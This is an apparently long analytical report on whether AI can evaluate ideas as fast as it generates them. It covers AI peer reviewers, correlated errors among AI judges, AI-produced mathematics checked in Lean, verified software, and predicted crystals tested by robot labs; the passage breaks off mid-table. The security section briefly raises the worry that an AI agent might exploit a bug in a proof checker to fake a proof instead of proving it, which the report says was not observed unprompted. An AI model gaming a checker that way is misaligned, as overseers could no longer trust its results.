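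Jaffe and Sherburn also hid the score on four of their problems, and the efficiency of Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. With only four problems, the drop is not statistically significant. The experts could also see the score, so the lower figure probably understates how the model would compare with experts who could not. Still, one would expect a drop of this size if easy feedback explains much of the models' success.

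AI models can therefore already replace some scarce tests when people have defined success and can measure it easily. Answering an open question still requires someone who can tell a real answer from a merely plausible one. Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers because grading each one took an expert on that exact question days.

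## Experiments with AI as the evaluator

The usual reply to the evaluation bottleneck is that AI will evaluate ideas as fast as it generates them. An imperfect AI evaluator can still be useful, but its mistakes do more damage when good ideas are rarer.

Suppose 10 of 1,000 candidates are good, and an AI screen passes 90 percent of the good ones and 5 percent of the bad ones. It passes 9 good candidates and about 50 bad ones, so about 15 percent of those that pass are good. A laboratory that can test 50 candidates would find about 8 good ones on average if it picked from those that passed, compared with 0.5 if it picked at random from all 1,000.

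If someone adds 9,000 more candidates, all bad, only one in 1,000 is good. The same 9 good candidates pass, but so do about 500 bad ones. Good candidates then make up about 2 percent of those that pass, and the 50 slots yield 0.9 successes on average.

Improving the screen's ability to recognize good ideas would barely help. If it passed every good candidate in the original thousand, the share of passed ideas that are good would rise only from 15 to 17 percent. Cutting the pass rate for bad candidates from 5 to 1 percent would raise that share to 48 percent. An AI evaluator therefore has to be very good at rejecting bad ideas, and most experiments don't measure this ability directly.

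### Planted errors

Researchers have tested AI evaluators most in peer review, in which experts assess a paper before publication. One method is to insert known errors into papers and count how many an AI reviewer finds. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in copies of 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors ranged from a change in a number's second decimal place to percentages that added up to more than 100. The best system in astrophysics found 71 percent of the errors, and a different system did best in machine learning, finding 81 percent.

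The share of errors found depended heavily on the model and its instructions. With the same one-sentence instruction, GPT-5.5 found about 60 percent of the astrophysics errors and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 12 percent. Longer instructions raised the figure for Claude Code, a coding agent, from 29 to 61 percent, because it then wrote programs to check the numbers instead of just reading the paper. But it never opened the cited papers, although it could have. Skepthical, a system built by Zubeldia and colleagues, always opens them. It found 47 percent of the planted citation errors in astrophysics, while no other system found more than 27 percent.

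For most systems, fewer than 10 percent of complaints about clean copies of the papers were clearly false. Complaints about mathematics were false much more often, at 30 percent in astrophysics and 67 percent in machine learning. AI models also did most of this marking, and a human checked their records of detected errors for only one paper.

Missing information seems harder to notice than wrong information. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71, for about 30 cents a paper, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all deletions. One removed a statement that the authors had reported all their measures, and its absence should have made a careful reviewer ask about unreported ones.

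Planted errors may also differ from the ones scientists make. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, a survey by Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), describes a 2025 test of AI models on 91 real errors in published papers. No model found more than 21 percent of them, and at most 6 percent of the problems a model reported matched a known error. Those models are now old, so the low scores may have little to do with whether the errors were real or planted.

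An AI reviewer can also find an error without marking the paper down for it. Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, broke the reasoning of 133 accepted papers, for example by turning a correlation into a causal claim. Compared with harmless edits such as switching to British spelling, this made no significant difference to the scores, tone or attention to soundness of AI reviews. They tested models such as GPT-4.1, and current ones would probably do better. But the newer tests count an error as caught if the review mentions it, whatever the review concludes about the paper, so they don't measure whether an AI screen would reject a paper with a fatal flaw.

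### AI reviews at real conferences

The AI conference AAAI provided an AI review for each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review for its 2026 meeting. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that this took less than a day and cost less than $1 per paper. The AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations and did not replace any human reviewers.

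In a voluntary survey, 54 percent of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20 percent did not. Respondents rated them better than human reviews at spotting technical errors, but the most common written complaint was poor judgment of novelty and significance. Only 14 percent of the reviewers and committee members who responded said the AI review had changed their view of the paper.

A test with planted errors suggests a similar weakness in the same system. The system caught 64 percent of the 783 errors, compared with 43 percent for a single simple prompt, but only 45 percent of the errors about a paper's significance. The stage that looked for such errors had caught 53 percent, so the system dropped some of them when it compiled its final review.

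Individual criticisms from AI can be very good. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, asked 45 scientists to rate 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The scientists judged 60 percent of GPT-5.2's criticisms to be correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48 percent for the best human reviewer of each paper. However, only 86 percent of GPT-5.2's criticisms were correct, compared with 92 percent for those reviewers. The AI reviewers could make at most five points each, which probably raised their averages because human reviewers also listed minor points. When two scientists rated the same criticism, they agreed on its significance only 60 percent of the time.

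AI can also help human evaluators instead of replacing them. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025) reports a randomized trial at the 2025 ICLR conference in which more than 20,000 reviews received optional AI suggestions. Of the reviewers who got suggestions, 27 percent revised their reviews, and authors and reviewers had longer discussions afterwards. The trial is good evidence that AI can improve how people write reviews, but it doesn't show that the conference accepted better papers.

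De Freitas and colleagues describe a field experiment by Lane and colleagues in which people screening ideas received AI recommendations to pass or reject them. Recommendations without explanations improved their decisions. When the AI system added a written explanation, people followed the recommendations more often but decided no better than people working without AI. They read the submissions less closely, especially in borderline cases, apparently because they relied on the explanation instead of checking for themselves.

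Kireyev and colleagues studied 153 idea contests with more than 74,000 submissions. Combining AI and human ratings let the organizers find all the finalists while reading 28 percent fewer submissions. Most of that reduction came from weighting the human ratings better, so the study is only weak evidence that AI judges ideas well.

### Predicted successes and simulated customers

An evaluator that could predict the results of experiments would save far more work than one that checks finished papers. In the TasteVal study, models predicted the scores of small machine-learning experiments with some success, but they had access to the results of similar experiments. Systems described as picking promising research usually predict something other than experimental results.

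Khosrowi's *Automating Pursuitworthiness* describes several experiments in which AI evaluates research ideas. The makers of one system, SciMuse, had 110 research group leaders rate how interesting they found 4,400 AI-generated ideas, then trained models to predict the ratings. Other systems predict which pairs of concepts scientists will study together, or which pairs will attract many citations. Interest and citations are poor measures of whether an idea will succeed. In the study where researchers spent 100 hours on each idea, the AI proposals that reviewers had found most exciting tended to disappoint.

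Biologists at Imperial College London tested Google's "AI co-scientist" with a question about how genes move between bacteria that they had already answered in unpublished experiments. Its top-ranked hypothesis matched their answer. This is impressive, but we can't tell from a single success how often the system's top-ranked hypotheses are wrong.

Companies can also replace the test with a simulation. De Freitas and colleagues review studies in which language models answer surveys in place of shoppers. For existing products, the models' estimates of what people would pay are often roughly right on average, but they don't capture how groups of customers differ, which a company needs to know to decide whom to sell to.

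Even simple experiments with simulated shoppers can go wrong. When Gui and Toubia varied the prices of everyday goods, real shoppers bought less as prices rose, but GPT-4's simulated demand stayed flat or went up. The model seems to have treated a high price as a sign of a more upmarket setting. Giving it a competing product's price created a new problem, because the simulated shoppers then always bought below that price and never above it. Telling the model that an experimenter was varying the price, and over what range, worked better.

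Some researchers build "digital twins", simulations of particular people based on their earlier survey answers. One set of twins behaved too rationally. Unlike real people, they did not let money already spent keep them tied to a bad choice, and habits like that affect whether customers abandon an old product for a new one. Correcting simulated answers with a small human survey can reduce both errors and costs, but using them uncorrected can make estimates worse. Like simulations of battery materials, simulated customers are therefore most useful for narrowing a long list, which real customers can then evaluate.

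### Why nine judges can amount to two votes

A laboratory that doesn't trust one AI screen might add a second, but models trained on much the same text often share mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the chance that two models both accept a false claim as

p₁ × p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

p₁ and p₂ are the rates at which each model accepts false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is zero if the errors are independent and one if the models always make the same errors. In the study, ρ averaged 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families when readings of the models' internal activity were taken as their verdicts on simple factual claims. The table applies those figures to the thousand candidates, assuming that mistakes about good candidates overlap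 to the same degree.

| Screening | Good ones that pass | Bad ones that pass | Share that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One screen | 9.0 | 50 | 15% |
| Two screens, ρ = 0.36 | 8.4 | 19 | 30% |
| Two screens, ρ = 0.26 | 8.3 | 15 | 36% |
| Two independent screens | 8.1 | 2.5 | 77% |

A second screen is still worth having, but it helps much less than a laboratory would expect if it assumed the two screens' errors were independent. Choosing a model from another family helps only a little. In the experiments by Gorbett and colleagues, where individual models made more mistakes than in this example, using different families made almost no consistent difference to how often both models accepted a false claim.

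A consistency check can detect some shared errors even when the right answers are unknown. If two models each accept both "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", both must be wrong about one of the claims. But if both accept only the false claim, their answers are consistent and the check misses the error.

For a larger panel, the standard measure is the effective number of independent votes. If k judges are equally variable and their errors have an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average error is (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)/k times that of a single judge. For independent judges it would be 1/k, so the panel is worth

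n = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation was 0.39, which makes n about 2.2. Even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

The nine-judge panel's majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single judge and about 94 percent for a simulated panel of independent judges. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9 percent of the time. An answer counted as correct if most of 100 people had chosen it, and Kohli deliberately included many sentences that people disagreed about, so some of the shared mistakes may be reasonable readings.

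Panels of models do sometimes beat their best member. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and prompts to judge product data for online shops. Their votes were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, but the panel still did better than any single combination. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), by contrast, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84 percent of the time, while the best model was right 91 percent of the time. At least one model knew the answer to 98 percent of the questions, but a majority vote can't identify the right answer when most of the models are wrong.

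Peer review is more forgiving because one correct complaint is enough to catch an error, provided someone can check it. So Litvak could raise the number of errors caught from 71 to 93 by pooling the systems' reviews. But someone then has to read all the complaints, and the best system alone made 512 about ten papers.

Shared mistakes can also bias AI judges towards similar models, even when the judges don't recognize those models' work or prefer their style. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random guessing. The overlap was greater among more accurate models, even those from different companies. A judge that shares a model's mistake will mark the wrong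 answer as correct, so judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company. They also underrated stronger models, because they marked correct answers as wrong on questions they couldn't answer.

### Deciding what deserves pursuit

There is good evidence that AI can search papers for many kinds of technical error and help reviewers write better reports. Formal proof checking is even more reliable. AI systems can also take minutes to choose between papers, judge their significance or predict how people will react to a new product, but the experiments so far don't show that relying on these verdicts leads to better choices.

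Khosrowi raises a more basic worry about letting machines decide which ideas deserve pursuit. People set the goal for AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, but a system that recommends research topics influences the goals themselves. If it forecasts that a topic will flourish, funders and scientists may take it up and make the forecast come true. The system's accuracy would then be poor evidence that its recommendations were good, because the neglected topics might have done better. Even an accurate forecast of discoveries would not settle whether a rare disease deserves research money, which is partly a moral and political question.

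Khosrowi also doubts that such systems can lead to really new discoveries, since they learn only from research that somebody chose to do and managed to publish. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) suggests that AI reviewers may be bad at recognizing failure because more than 85 percent of published results are positive. That explanation is plausible but untested. Some systems are designed to look for promising ideas that scientists are unlikely to think of, so machine recommendations don't necessarily make research more conventional.

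Human panels have similar faults. De Freitas and colleagues note that people tend to associate novelty with impracticality, and that panels develop unspoken assumptions about what looks promising. An AI system trained on a panel's decisions would copy those assumptions, and people may find it harder to challenge than a colleague. De Freitas and colleagues recommend training on results after launch instead, but rejected ideas have no such results because they never launch.

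A laboratory can quickly learn how many bad ideas its AI screen lets through, but it needs far more tests to learn how many good ones the screen rejects. To find out, it could test some of the rejects. In the first example, the screen rejects about 940 candidates, one of them good. Testing 50 of these at random would use up all the laboratory's test slots and find the good one only about 5 percent of the time.

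## Mathematics and software, where many checks are fast

A laboratory that relies on AI to screen ideas may never learn which good ones it rejected. Mathematicians have a much better check in proof-checking programs such as Lean, and in 2026 AI systems began solving open problems by the hundred. Mathematics is therefore the closest thing yet to a natural experiment on what happens when ideas become easy to both generate and verify. It is an imperfect guide to laboratory science, because mathematicians also don't need furnaces, patients or permits.

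### 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, all from an unreleased model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, note that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on roughly 9 percent. The manuscripts solve 63 percent of the 372 completely and settle special cases of another 27 percent. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent.

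OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues convert, very roughly, to between $100 and $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each of the 372 problems took about 11 attempts and cost between $1,000 and $11,000. This can be calculated only because OpenAI published the number of problems it had tried. When the company released ten earlier results in August, Willison (2026) pointed out in *1st August 2026* that it had not said how many other problems it had spent money on without solving them.

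djbinder (2026) writes in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems within a few months. Some of the problems that AI has solved are very well known. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used internal Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous of all. Only a few years earlier, people had mocked leading models for failing to multiply numbers consistently.

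Mistakes surfaced quickly. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others used. By 10 October, another 14 papers had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at the frontier. Those 17 papers are 2.4 percent of the 722, but the figure includes only errors found in four days. Further errors could also spread, because the papers depend on each other. For example, one paper's proof that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions uses two other new results from the release.

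About 45 percent of the papers came with some Lean code, but none of the three withdrawn papers did. Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on the blog of the Imperial College mathematician Kevin Buzzard, reported on 12 November that nobody had yet run all the necessary tests on many of the papers. Anyone could have run them, and he had no reason to expect failures. The model had needed about three hours per result, but people still hadn't finished checking the results five weeks later.

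### What Lean checks

To formalize a result in Lean, a person writes a statement of the theorem and a proof. Lean breaks the proof into very small steps, and a program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the rules. The check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof, how long it is or whether anyone understands it.

People still have to check the statement. Xena gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b and c, and every n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. In Lean the natural numbers include zero, so the statement is false when a = b = c = 0.

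That mistake would show up as soon as someone tried to prove the theorem. A true statement that is weaker than intended is more dangerous. If someone accidentally required n to be both at least 3 and less than 3, no number would qualify, and Lean would still accept a very short proof. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) argues that checking a translation still takes far less work than checking a proof. How much less depends on how many of the definitions are already in Mathlib, a library of formal mathematics that experts have checked. The table gives figures from Xena, Leech and colleagues, and Quanta Magazine.

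| Result | What a person has to read, beyond Mathlib | The argument behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | A few lines | 13 million lines of Lean |
| A partial result towards the Riemann hypothesis | 9 lines | A 199-page paper |
| Classification of finite simple groups | About 5,600 lines of definitions | Tens of thousands of pages |
| Hodge conjecture | More than 10,000 lines | None; the code only states the conjecture |

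The classification lists the building blocks of all finite groups, the structures that mathematicians use to describe symmetry. A start-up called Axiom Math formalized it in November with a library of AI-written definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list. He thinks the best evidence for the statement being right is that Axiom's system proved it. If one of the definitions were wrong, the list would probably be wrong too, and the system could not have proved it. This is a good argument for a theorem that mathematicians already believed, but it is weaker for a new result, because nobody knows in advance whether the intended statement is true.

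The theorem stated in Lean may also differ from the one in the paper. Of the 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its code is only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered the conjecture, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" next to the paper could easily have assumed that it did.

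A contributor to Lean Zulip (2025), a discussion forum, lists other common faults in supposed solutions to open problems: the code doesn't compile, its author has changed the theorem, or the proof assumes extra axioms. Even compiling a proof can take a lot of memory. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory before he could say anything about the proof.

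All these checks take far less time than reading a long proof, and AI systems can help with several of them. But someone has to write a formal statement before a machine can check anything. Left to Solve, a website where people set AI agents to work on open problems, lists 57,410 problems. Only 1,939 of these, about 3 percent, have a formal statement in Lean.

In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support large-scale formalization but warn that a hurried effort would probably do lasting damage. For example, a slightly wrong definition could do such damage because later work builds on it. Thousands of proofs that relied on the definition could all pass the kernel, and correcting it might break them all.

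### Old proofs and new ones

Writing formal proofs used to be so tedious that few mathematicians did it. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* traces how quickly that changed. In May 2026, Meta released formal versions of 26 textbooks that were full of errors. In September, a group of Anthropic's agents formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and experts accepted the result. By November, Anthropic could do the same work in 30 hours. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that it took 17 hours to formalize and verify the proof of a new result, that a smooth fluid at rest can develop a singularity in finite time.

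Formal checking has also begun to clear a backlog of older proofs. In 2013, Harald Helfgott announced a proof that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. The first version had problems, and the argument eventually grew to more than 500 pages. It received a formal check in November 2026. While formalizing the classification of finite simple groups, Axiom Math found 96 errors in 47 published papers that human checking had missed. All were minor and correctable, and apparently none affected the theorem.

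Authors can also verify their own work before anyone else sees it, using instructions in Taylor's *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026) that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can follow. This relieves referees of the most tiresome part of their job. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a "trust bottleneck" that exists because no researcher can personally verify every result they use. A formal proof lets mathematicians build on the work of people they have never met.

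The order of events suggests that easy verification was not the only cause of the flood of new results. The models could evidently solve famous problems without producing a formal proof of each one. In May, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about unit distances that Paul Erdős had made 80 years earlier. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that a group of experts vouched for that proof by reading it, while the ten results of August came with Lean certificates. More than half of October's papers had no complete Lean proof.

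Fast checks may still have helped indirectly by giving AI systems exact feedback during training. It is hard to say how much they helped, because the same models became better at both finding proofs and formalizing them.

Mathematicians have always had some results that were hard to find and easy to check. Leonhard Euler conjectured in the eighteenth century that four positive fifth powers could never add up to another fifth power. In 1966, Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin found with a computer that

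27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵,

which anyone with a calculator can confirm in a minute. If AI had succeeded only with problems like this, its progress would say little about the rest of mathematics. But only 78 of the 372 results in OpenAI's release, or 21 percent, are counterexamples, and some counterexamples need a long proof themselves. The unit distance disproof is one of these.

### New, important and understood

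Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than n. The disproof of this geometric conjecture draws on class field theory, an advanced part of number theory. In *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines*, Gary Marcus quotes the mathematician Thomas Bloom, who thinks AI systems succeed by combining great patience with knowledge of "a vast array of technical machinery". They follow paths that a person might have dismissed as not worth the time.

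October's results include more combinations of this kind. The partial result towards the Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. It shows that no zero has a real part above 7/8, whereas earlier mathematicians could rule out only a thin region. Leech and colleagues report that the paper's stated contribution is to make two existing methods of comparison compatible. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick, which replaces a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave over long periods. OpenAI's model used the trick, and two papers that rely on it, to solve two problems that Sauer says "could not be farther apart".

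These examples fit the idea that AI can combine fields that no single person has mastered. They also show that a strange combination is much easier to evaluate when the proof has been formally checked. A geometer who knows no number theory can still trust the conclusion, although learning from the argument takes more work.

Lean does not show whether a result is new. Bloom runs a website listing Erdős's open problems. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 of them changed from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, but that some had been solved years earlier without anyone updating the list. Bloom also had to decide what the more ambiguous problems meant. A proof checker also does not settle who deserves credit. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026) covers a dispute over whether OpenAI's August papers met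 academic standards. OpenAI replied that it took responsibility for the papers' correctness and would make small updates.

Judging importance is harder still. Leech and colleagues count 90 of the top 500 open problems among OpenAI's October results, but AI systems compiled that ranking. Epoch AI relies on a board of mathematicians to sort results on its own collection of problems by significance (*About FrontierMath*). A correct theorem can be a theoretical landmark and still have no immediate use. One October paper gives a faster algorithm for the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into frequencies. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, doesn't expect anyone to use it soon. On a billion data points, the new algorithm reduces the running time given by the formula by less than one part in a billion.

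Aaronson nevertheless expects practical uses to follow if mathematicians understand the new ideas in all 372 solutions. At three hours each, the 372 results took about 1,100 hours of ChatGPT Pro computing, or a month and a half for one subscriber. Understanding the 722 papers would take one specialist 28 years of full-time work if each paper took two weeks. Hundreds of specialists could in principle finish in a few weeks, but each paper needs someone from the right field who is willing to put other research aside.

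They might also hesitate to start because new results can supersede old ones before anyone has absorbed the old ones. The full Riemann hypothesis, which puts every nontrivial zero at a real part of exactly 1/2, was proved about six weeks after the 7/8 result. Anyone who had spent October on those 199 pages may still have learned a useful method, but the theorem was already out of date for the zeta function.

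OpenAI plans to fund workshops and conferences on understanding major AI results. Before October it had also begun working with an outside group of mathematicians on how to review and announce them. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* says the pace had surprised even the company's mathematicians. Aaronson mentions another possibility, leaving AI to understand and apply the results as well. If AI systems can use one theorem to prove the next without a human reader, human understanding will not limit how fast theorems appear, though it will still limit what people get out of mathematics.

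### Programs that have to keep working

Programmers have had fast checks for decades. A compiler rejects code that breaks the rules of the language, and a test runs the program on an input and compares the result with the right answer. Many tests take less than a second, but each covers only one input. A function of two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion a second would take about 10^22 years, but a proof can cover them all.

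Until recently, such proofs took far too much work for most software. Langley (2026), in *We have proof automation now*, cites seL4, an operating-system kernel that its engineers proved correct. They spent about ten times as long on the proofs as on designing and writing the program, and wrote more than 20 lines of proof for every line of code. Langley expects language models to take over most of this work, since the proof's form hardly matters once the statement is right.

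Suppose a program takes one month to build and ten to prove correct. If AI could do the proofs instantly, the total would fall from eleven months to one. But if people still had to spend one of those ten months working out exactly what the program should do, the total would fall only to two.

That remaining month is hard to remove, because software has the same problem with statements as mathematics. A specification for a sorting program might require only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list would satisfy it, so the specification must also require the output to contain exactly the same items as the input. Those two requirements are enough for sorting, but two sentences can't capture what a hospital needs from its records system.

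Software also changes far more often than theorems do. A company may want its payment system to do something different next month. Each change to the code can break its correctness proof, and the seL4 team had to structure its proofs so that repairs would take less work. AI could make those repairs easy, but a person who wants new behaviour still has to decide what it is and what else it might affect. Existing tests are little help with this because they check for the old behaviour.

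AI also makes security flaws easier to find, and every real flaw then needs a repair. In 2026, AI models became very good at finding bugs in proof checkers such as Lean, including bugs that could let a false proof through. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner 2026) describes a short spike in such discoveries. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of writing the proof it had been asked for, but Breitner has not seen one do so without being told to.

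On 30 July he began designing a safer checker with Claude. He abandoned the first approach because it was too slow. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that by mid-October Lean came with four extra checkers. Claude had written one of them, con-leche, under close human supervision, along with a proof that it never accepts a contradiction, assuming ordinary set theory is consistent. Con-leche can recheck the whole of Mathlib in about 100 seconds, and mathematicians used it when they rushed to test the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November.

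A bug in the software that turns con-leche into a working program could still cause mistakes. Another checker, con-ron, therefore runs the same method in a different programming language, where the same bug is very unlikely to exist. This is a better second check than a panel of similar AI judges, because the programmers chose con-ron for its different weaknesses.

Lean's developers repaired their checker in a few months, but unlike most developers, they didn't have to argue about whether a report was serious, because a checker that accepts a false theorem is plainly broken. In an ordinary program, a crash may or may not give an attacker a way in, and finding out can take an expert hours. If each report takes two hours to investigate, a hundred plausible reports a day would keep 25 people busy full-time, even if most were wrong. An AI system that attached a working demonstration to every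 report would save much of that time. The maintainers would still have to write a fix that doesn't break anything else, and users would have to install it.

Willison mentions that Anthropic spent $100,000 on computing when Claude found cryptographic weaknesses last summer. A machine can check the mathematics of an attack, but it takes people who know how systems are used to work out which ones the attack threatens and how urgently to replace them. Replacing a method used in millions of devices may take years, however quickly the weakness was found.

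## Materials and medicine, where tests are slow

Computers can often check a formal proof within minutes, but chemists need days to test whether one predicted crystal forms, and doctors need years to test whether one drug works. AI has already multiplied the number of candidates in materials and medicine, so researchers can count how many pass each stage.

### 380,000 stable crystals

The most famous batch of candidates came in 2023 from GNoME, a Google DeepMind system that predicts whether a crystal would be stable. A crystal counts as stable if its atoms could not lower their energy by rearranging into a mixture of other known compounds. *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning* (Merchant and Cubuk, 2023) reported 2.2 million new crystals that were stable compared with everything known before. After the team also compared the new crystals with each other, 380,000 still counted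 as stable. Chemists and earlier computer searches had found 48,000 stable crystals in total.

Most of these crystals were recombinations. About 61 percent came from swapping elements in structures the system already had, according to Aduru (2026) in *Chemistry-resolved disagreement between Materials Project-compatible PBE(+U) and r2SCAN stability verdicts*. *Computed materials proposals depart from the structural memory of experimental discovery* (2026) examines 5,000 of the published entries. Only 3.6 percent use a set of elements that also appears in a crystal experimenters have recorded since 1980, but 76.8 percent combine their elements in familiar proportions.

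Merchant and Cubuk found that other laboratories had independently made 736 of the crystals, and took this as proof that the predictions reflect reality. It is good evidence for those 736, which are 0.2 percent of the stable set. But it can't be used to calculate a success rate, because nobody knows how many of the other crystals chemists had tried and failed to make.

In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, the experienced materials chemists Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) found "scant evidence" of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. About 11 percent of the entries contain highly radioactive elements such as actinium or plutonium. The chemists also picked ten entries at random and found that each had essentially the same structure as a known crystal.

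Their main objection is that GNoME's calculations miss disorder. Terbium and samarium atoms are so similar that in a real crystal they would almost certainly occupy the same sites at random. The calculations describe crystals at absolute zero, where nothing favours random mixing, so GNoME can assign each metal its own sites and list the result as a new crystal. The real compound would be a slight variation on a known one. Cheetham and Seshadri still welcome a longer list, since most breakthroughs in their field have come from exploring compounds already on record.

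Whether a crystal is labeled stable can depend on the method of calculation. Aduru compared GNoME's stability labels for 139,541 crystals with those from a second, more demanding method, which reversed 13 percent of them. The rate ranged from 4 percent for one group of metal compounds to 31 percent for one group of oxides. Nobody knows which method is right about any particular crystal, but a laboratory could use these differences to decide which crystals to recheck. If it can recalculate only 20 percent of them, choosing by composition and by how narrowly they qualified as stable finds 46 percent of the disagreements, compared with 20 percent for a random choice.

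### What formed in the furnace

Newer tests of databases like GNoME have also been disappointing. In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) tested 34 compounds that three public databases list as stable or nearly so. They melted the ingredients together with an electric arc, baked some samples for a week at 1,000 °C and examined the results with X-rays.

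Six of the 34 formed a predicted structure, and only three of those were clearly new compounds. Two formed a different arrangement of the same atoms. In ten, elements that should have had separate sites were mixed, much as Cheetham and Seshadri had warned. Most of the others separated into several compounds. Di Gianluca and colleagues used only one method of synthesis, so some of the predicted compounds that failed to form might still do so under other conditions.

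Screening the candidates with an existing model would have avoided more than a third of the experiments without losing any of the new compounds. The model estimates from the chemical formula alone how likely a compound is to be disordered. It put that chance above 50 percent for at least a dozen of the 34, and none of those formed the predicted structure. However, several compounds that the model rated as almost certain to be ordered also failed, so it is better at rejecting bad candidates than at identifying good ones.

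Success rates also vary widely with the choice of candidates. Di Gianluca and colleagues describe a test by Gautier and colleagues in which 15 of 16 predicted compounds formed, and one by Narayan and colleagues in which none of 15 did. Gautier's team may have succeeded because it stayed within one chemical family that chemists understand well. If so, the best results came where human judgment had already narrowed the search.

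### A robot laboratory and its X-rays

The obvious way to test more candidate materials is to automate their synthesis. In Popular Science's *Tony Stark would love this new experimental materials lab*, Gerbrand Ceder, a materials scientist at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, says that a chemist working by hand can make a new compound in two weeks with luck, but may still have nothing after six months. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes the A-Lab, which Ceder's team built to automate this work.

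Models trained on published recipes propose up to five ways to make each target material. Robots weigh and mix the powders, heat them and carry them to an X-ray machine, and software uses the X-ray pattern to identify what has formed. If the target makes up less than half of the sample, another program proposes a new recipe. The program keeps a record of which ingredients have reacted with each other, so it can skip recipes whose outcome is already known. For some targets, this removed up to 80 percent of the possible experiments.

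The A-Lab tried 353 recipes for 57 targets in 17 days. At that rate, one laboratory would need about 310 years to attempt all of GNoME's 380,000 crystals, and a hundred laboratories would need about three years.

The team first announced 41 new materials. A few months later, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) argued in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* that none were new. They judged two thirds to be disordered versions of known compounds. Such disorder is easy to miss because two metals on separate sites can give nearly the same X-ray pattern as the same metals mixed at random. A more complicated model of a crystal also usually fits the data a little better, even when it is wrong. The software had looked for evidence of the target without properly ruling out known materials.

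Szymanski and colleagues rechecked the patterns by hand. In their *Author Correction*, they confirm 36 compounds, class four as inconclusive and remove one that had been in the training data by mistake. They also explain that "novel" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. In the corrected paper, they count a partly disordered version of a target as a success, but Di Gianluca and colleagues do not.

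| A-Lab's 17 days | Number |
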